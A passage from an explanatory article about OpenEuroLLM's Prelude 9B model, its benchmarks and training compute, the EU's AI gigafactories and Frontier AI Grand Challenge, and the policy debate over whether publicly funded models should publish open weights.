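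The German news site KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) examined the charts for German. On average, Prelude scored higher than the other fully open models compared, including EuroLLM 1.5 9B, the Swiss Apertus 8B and the American Olmo 3 7B. It also beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was more than two years old by then. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B was clearly better in German, and Prelude matched or beat it only on individual tests such as CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage. The two models scored about the same when averaged over many languages.

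These are good results for a first model, particularly the multilingual average, because Alibaba has far more money and computing power and does not publish its training data. But the consortium ran the tests and chose the competitors, and it acknowledges that it did not explicitly check the German tests for overlap with the training data. The model's lead in German over other open models could therefore shrink a little under independent testing.

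### What was missing at release

The first gap was in the training data, because OpenEuroLLM was still preparing the data from the last 20% of the run, about 2 trillion tokens, for release. Until that phase, the developers kept the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, at its maximum. They then lowered it steadily so that the model could settle. Developers often save their best data for this phase, which makes it important for the finished model. OpenEuroLLM published checkpoints from before and after the phase, but as GeekRadar points out, outsiders cannot reconstruct the whole run until the data is released.

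Prelude also came without instruction tuning or safety training. Developers normally add these after pre-training, using examples of questions and good answers and teaching the model to refuse some harmful requests. OpenEuroLLM warns against using Prelude as a chatbot without further work. It promised a version with this later training "in the next few weeks", and the work had at least begun. *OELLM 9B 256K SFT* describes an experimental model by the Hugging Face user birgermoell as the first stage of an OpenEuroLLM instruction-tuning experiment on LUMI.

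For now, Prelude is mainly useful to researchers and to companies that want to adapt a model themselves. KIberblick recommends it to teams training a model for a specialist field or a single language, and advises anyone who wants an in-house assistant to wait. The weights take up about 18 GB, so one graphics card with enough memory can run it. Researchers also get checkpoints from roughly every 20 billion tokens of training, which are rarer. If the finished model makes a mistake in Norwegian, for example, they can go back through the checkpoints to find when it first appeared.

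### How small the training run was

A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed to train a model at six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For Prelude this gives

6 × (9.095 × 10⁹ parameters) × (10¹³ tokens) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations.

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Prelude took about one-eighteenth of that.

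The gap between this project and the gigafactories is larger still. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second if a training run used 40% of their capacity. At that rate, it would match the number of operations used to train Prelude in about four hours and reach the AI Act's threshold in about three days.

This is an idealised estimate. Prelude's developers adjusted the weights after each batch of 8.4 million tokens. If 100,000 chips shared a batch, each would process only 84 tokens, far too few to use the chips fully. The estimate still shows that the two ventures differ greatly in scale, and that a gigafactory makes sense only for training much larger models or serving a great many users at once.

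The same work takes much longer on Leonardo. Sedlák notes in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* that the machine uses Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format that Prelude uses. Running without interruption at 40% of that speed, 1,024 of them would need about 49 days, or 1.2 million GPU hours.

Other European teams have trained larger models than Prelude with public support. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model with 22.6 billion parameters, two and a half times as many as Prelude, for the 24 official EU languages and some others. The Latvian company Tilde trained a base model of just over 30 billion parameters on LUMI with Commission funding, and TildeAI's *TildeOpen 30b* lists a licence that allows reuse with attribution. Tilde used only about 2 trillion tokens, but sampled the languages evenly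 at the beginning and end of training so that English would not crowd out the smaller ones. Prelude's advantages are that it trained on about five times as many tokens as Tilde's model and that its developers published unusually detailed training records.

Private European developers build much larger models. Mistral's Large 4, whose weights the company released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, about 110 times as many as Prelude.

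### Money, partners and the next model

Critics doubted from the start that the project could compete. The TechCrunch article called its budget "a drop in the ocean" beside the spending of the large AI companies, and reported that many people questioned whether so many different organisations could work together effectively. The criticism of the budget is partly justified, since €37.4 million divided equally among 20 partners over three years comes to about €620,000 a year each, enough for a small research team.

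But that figure leaves out computing time, probably the largest cost, which the project gets from EuroHPC. At an illustrative price of €2 per GPU hour, the grant of December 2025 would be worth another €20 million. Several of the supercomputing centres are also partners, so the consortium has their engineers as well as their machines. A public project can also be useful without matching OpenAI. Prelude's results suggest that the consortium can build a competitive small model, which was in some doubt in 2025.

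The criticism of the consortium's size has held up better. In the March 2026 progress report, Hajič himself called it "a challenging task" to build an open multilingual model in the public sector with a large consortium. He thanked "especially the core partners", which suggests that a smaller group does much of the work. He also reported "significant challenges, especially in securing more compute for creating the final models", a problem that better organisation would not solve. The consortium had been granted 10 million GPU hours three months earlier, and it confirmed in the same report that it would need more.

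The next model is to have 32 billion parameters. OpenEuroLLM's page for Prelude describes this larger model as "in its opening bars". The project has not announced how much data it will use, but if it uses 10 trillion tokens, as it did for Prelude, training will take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, still only a fifth of the AI Act's threshold. On chips like Leonardo's, at the same 40% utilisation, that would be about 4.3 million GPU hours. The 2025 grant would cover one such run, but a second attempt would use up most of the remaining hours, and the project also needs hours from that grant for experiments and instruction tuning. The consortium has until 31 January 2028 to deliver its final models.

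## Whether publicly supported models should be open

OpenEuroLLM has published Prelude for anyone to use and modify, but a company that trains a model in a gigafactory will probably be free to keep it secret. In the tender, EuroHPC JU sets minimum requirements for sovereignty, energy and computing performance, but none for publishing models. It presents confidentiality as a selling point, arguing that companies and public administrations will move their most sensitive work to a gigafactory only if their "proprietary AI models remain under their exclusive control".

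EuroHPC does ask bidders to use open-source software to run the facility, and evaluators will consider this when they score the bids. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), published on 3 June, also calls for an open-source software stack for the gigafactories, but it assures future users that their proprietary models will remain under "exclusive EU oversight". An operator could therefore run only open-source software while every customer trained a closed model there.

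When officials call the gigafactories open, they mostly mean access to the machines. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) promises computing and services for public and private users in the participating states. The phrase "open, collaborative development" in the InvestAI press release does not imply publication either, since engineers from several companies can work together on a shared machine and keep the result private. CERN shares its equipment, but it also released the source code of the World Wide Web software, which the Commission cites in its June document as a European open-source success.

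EuroHPC JU lets each state decide how to use its share of the computing time, so a ministry could still give its hours only to projects that publish their models. The EU could do the same with the hours it buys.

### Computing time in exchange for open weights

The EU has already offered computing time on its existing supercomputers in exchange for open models. In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to select one project to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year. The Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) says the competition is "expected to deliver open models". Cineca, the Italian supercomputing centre that hosts Leonardo, describes a firmer obligation. Its *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026)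 says the model must follow open science principles, "including open weights and architecture". A private company from the EU had to lead each bid, and applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters.

On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Its model is meant to cover all 24 official EU languages and "will be openly available", according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The Commission calls the model open-source, but the conditions Cineca lists do not mention training data. EUROPA could meet them with an open-weight model while disclosing less than OpenEuroLLM has.

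An earlier competition under the same EU-funded project, AI-BOOST, had weaker openness requirements. Its winners received supercomputer time to train models of at least 30 billion parameters. In return, each team had to publish what it had learned or make its model available for non-commercial use under an open-source licence, according to *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* from CORDIS, the Commission's research news service. A team could therefore keep its model closed if it published its findings. Even the licence option would not meet the definition of open source that the Commission adopted in June 2026, which does not allow a licence to exclude a field of use such as commerce.

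The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is a much larger undertaking than Prelude, although EUROPA will not have a gigafactory. On JUPITER alone, 2.5% of the capacity would be about 600 H100-equivalent chips. If they ran for a year at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would perform

600 × (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about 14 times the computation used for Prelude and three-quarters of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The prize is based on all of EuroHPC's machines, so a full grant could well take EUROPA past the threshold. A gigafactory with 100,000 such chips could do the same work in a little over two days.

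The estimate also explains why the organisers suggest a "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few. If every token used all 400 billion parameters, 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train on about 3 trillion tokens, less than a third of the number Prelude was trained on. If each token used 40 billion parameters, the same number of operations would be enough for about 32 trillion tokens.

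The Commission wants more such projects, though it has not made openness a general rule. Its June strategy supports the development of open AI models with "appropriate safeguards". In an annex, the Commission proposes to track how many relevant EU calls include open source or open models, and what share of the funded projects commit to or deliver them. This would show whether openness was spreading but would not require anyone to publish their models.

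### Parliament's position

The European Parliament has been friendly to open source but has not asked for open models. On 22 January 2026 it adopted a non-binding resolution, *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2026), by 471 votes to 68, with 71 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. Members wrote that the interoperability of digital systems "might benefit from policies such as open-source first and public money, public code".

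"Public money, public code" is a campaign slogan of the Free Software Foundation Europe, which wants governments to publish the software they pay for. Its *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) says that the Commission's June strategy could bring a "paradigm shift" towards this principle, but only with binding rules and long-term funding. Parliament did not go further and extend the principle from code to AI models, and it did not mention CERN.

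Members welcomed InvestAI and the gigafactories and expected the mix of public and private finance to "unlock unprecedented private investment". They called large infrastructure essential for "open and collaborative development of the most complex AI models", a phrase close to the Commission's own. They also saw value in models that run cheaply on ordinary hardware, because these let more people shape how AI is made and used. Prelude fits that description better than any model likely to be trained in a gigafactory.

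Parliament wants Europe's digital public infrastructure to use forms of governance in which "neither private companies nor governments maintain centralised control", and it counts a network of gigafactories as part of that infrastructure's base layer. The gigafactory programme does not fit this aim well, because companies will lead the gigafactories and decide how to use most of the capacity. The public governance body can veto some of their decisions, but this does little to remove central control.

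The Commission responded favourably in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026), which describes open source as a way to reduce dependence on outside vendors, and the gigafactories as a way to develop advanced models "trained on European data, governed by European rules". MLex's *Industry’s push for open-source, AI in tech sovereignty reflected in EU consultation* (2026) reports that the Commission had already told a member of Parliament in February that its consultation took account of industry calls to prioritise open source, particularly in AI. Those calls came in an open letter from Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and other companies. Some of the signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Mistral builds open-weight models, and Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing them.

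By May, members were more worried about access to models built by others. On 19 May 2026 they debated cybersecurity after the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told them that new models were making sophisticated attacks much easier and that vulnerabilities were being discovered faster than human experts could find them. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026) reports the speeches.

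Speakers from the centre-right EPP, the Social Democrats, the liberal Renew group and The Left called for a European strategy on these threats. Aura Salla of the EPP wanted to give European companies priority and deal with American ones only on a reciprocal basis. Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat, asked for "equivalent firepower" to Mythos. Bart Groothuis of Renew thought Europe had "a few months at most" to build its own systems, and proposed a certificate for AI security tools.

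The conservative ECR group also wanted advanced European models, and Milan Uhrík of the far-right ESN group wanted investment in European companies. Jaroslava Pokorná Jermanová, of the right-wing Patriots for Europe, instead emphasised protecting infrastructure and security tests and exercises. Among the Greens, Markéta Gregorová said that Europe must obtain access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible", while Sergey Lagodinsky wanted a European defence shield that used technology such as Mistral's.

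Two speakers from The Left made demands that could conflict. Leïla Chaibi called for investment in Mistral before it was "too late", and Elena Kountoura said that models with offensive cyber capabilities "must not be freely accessible without supervision". Both demands are reasonable, but anyone can download Mistral's main models and run them without supervision. If Mistral built a model equal to Mythos and released it in the same way, Europe would have its own supplier, but the model would be freely accessible without the supervision Kountoura wanted. Nobody addressed this conflict in the speeches that Agence Europe reports.

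Virkkunen replied that existing law provided the tools to deal with the risks and that the EU now had to apply it fully while strengthening its own capabilities. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, said that from 2 August the Commission would be able to use the AI Act to demand transparency and risk reduction from developers of advanced models.

### What the public pays for

People whose taxes helped pay for a model have a good claim to use it. The claim is strongest for OpenEuroLLM, since public funds covered much of its budget and nearly all of its computing time. It also applies to EUROPA, even though a private company leads the consortium, because the company knew the terms when it applied for the prize.

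The claim is weaker for most work in a gigafactory, where public buyers receive the computing time they pay for. If a bank rents some of the remaining capacity at a commercial price and trains a model to detect fraud, taxpayers have not paid for that model. Still, the gigafactory might never have been built without the public buyers, and that deserves something in return. EuroHPC asks for low prices, which seems more proportionate than a right to every customer's model.

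The case for publication is much stronger for models trained on the public's share of computing time, but a rule without exceptions would do harm. If a hospital used this time to adapt a model to patient records, publishing the weights could expose those records, because models can memorise parts of their training data. A start-up whose only product is its model would probably stay away, and start-ups are among the users the programme most wants to attract. A sensible rule would require publication of general-purpose models trained from scratch on public computing time, but exempt small commercial projects and work on confidential data. No such rule yet exists for the gigafactories' public share, but there is time to write one because the first machines are not due until 2028.

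Publication also benefits companies that paid nothing. An American cloud company could sell access to EUROPA's model the day after its release. Open Future, which campaigns for shared digital resources, argues in *Beyond Open Source* (2026) that those who profit most from shared software should help maintain it, and that "open source is just a license". It wants public institutions to look after shared resources over the long term, because otherwise Europe could replace "one set of corporate dependencies with another". This is a good argument for institutions that outlast a grant, but it does not show that free use by foreigners makes publication a mistake, since a French hospital loses nothing when a company in Seattle uses the same weights.

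### Independence from foreign suppliers

A European public authority that uses a closed American model depends on the company's prices and goodwill, and on American law. With open weights, the authority can run the model on its own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw it. A closed European model offers less protection than it seems to, because its developer can be sold, as OpenEuroLLM's co-leader Silo AI was. An American buyer would own whatever the developer had kept closed, but everyone would keep the weights already published.

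However, the same reasoning applies to foreign open models. Alibaba cannot withdraw the versions of Qwen that Europeans have downloaded, and OpenEuroLLM borrowed much of Prelude's design from Qwen 3. So independence is a reason to use open models, wherever they come from. The case for training them in Europe is that Alibaba may stop publishing new versions, does not disclose its training data, and has little reason to improve Qwen's Latvian. Prelude addresses all three concerns in a small way, though it performs best in the larger languages.

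Open Future adds that publishing code and weights will not make European AI independent if developers lack data. It sees a widening gap between open and proprietary developers. It calls for legal confirmation that the EU's copyright exceptions for text and data mining cover AI training on material that developers can lawfully access, and for a European stock of shared data managed by public data labs. Without these, it warns, Europe may produce capable models that depend on data outside its control. OpenEuroLLM's experience supports this. The project's first model relies on large web collections, a type of data whose rights the project had described as less clear, and most of the model's training text is English. Open weights also do not remove Europe's dependence on foreign chips.

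It is less clear whether independence requires a *frontier* model. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has proposed a dedicated "CERN for AI" costing €30–35 billion, roughly what the Commission hopes to raise for all seven gigafactories. Von der Leyen is probably right that Europe can do without its own frontier model for translation, document analysis and most office work, since a smaller model that an authority can run itself will often be enough. The best counterexample came from the May debate. A defender who wants to find the flaws in a power grid's software before an attacker does needs a model at least as good as the attacker's, and members were discussing how to obtain one from a company in California.

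### Weights that cannot be recalled

The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, block users, add filters or withdraw the model, but gives up most of that control by releasing the weights. Users can then run their copies unobserved, and modest further training is often enough to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The copies also remain in circulation if someone later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability.

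The risk of misuse is a poor reason to withhold a model like Prelude. Prelude has no safety training, but Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B is also free to download and performs better on many tests, so a criminal would gain almost nothing from Prelude that he did not already have. Researchers gain a great deal from its checkpoints and records. For models of this size, hardly anything counts against the arguments for openness based on public money and independence.

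Whether a frontier model should be open depends on what other models are already available. If people can download others that are just as good at breaking into computers, keeping a European one closed protects nobody. If the European model is clearly ahead, releasing it gives attackers and defenders a new tool at the same time, and defenders need time to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model is ahead. The Commission associates 400 billion parameters with the world's most advanced systems, but Mistral published a model with a trillion parameters in October.

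The organisers of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge want a model that will outperform the state of the art. In February 2026, before anyone could know what the model would be able to do, they promised that its weights would be open. If EUROPA falls short of the goal, as a consortium with perhaps a thousand or so chips may well do, publishing the weights will be safe enough and useful. If it succeeds, it will have built the kind of model that Kountoura does not want to be freely accessible. The organisers have not resolved this problem in public.

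Developers can release a model in stages or in part. A consortium could test a model for dangerous abilities, give hospitals, network operators and security agencies early access, and publish the weights a few months later, once those organisations had repaired the worst flaws in their systems. Or it could publish the training methods and smaller versions while keeping the largest model on European servers under supervision. Supervised access would still give public authorities a European supplier, but they would depend on that supplier's decisions, and outside researchers would learn less.

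EUROPA's obligations could conflict. According to Cineca, the model must comply fully with the AI Act. If its training passes the Act's threshold, the developer will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not the weights are open. But the consortium must also publish the weights, and withholding them is the most obvious way to reduce those risks.
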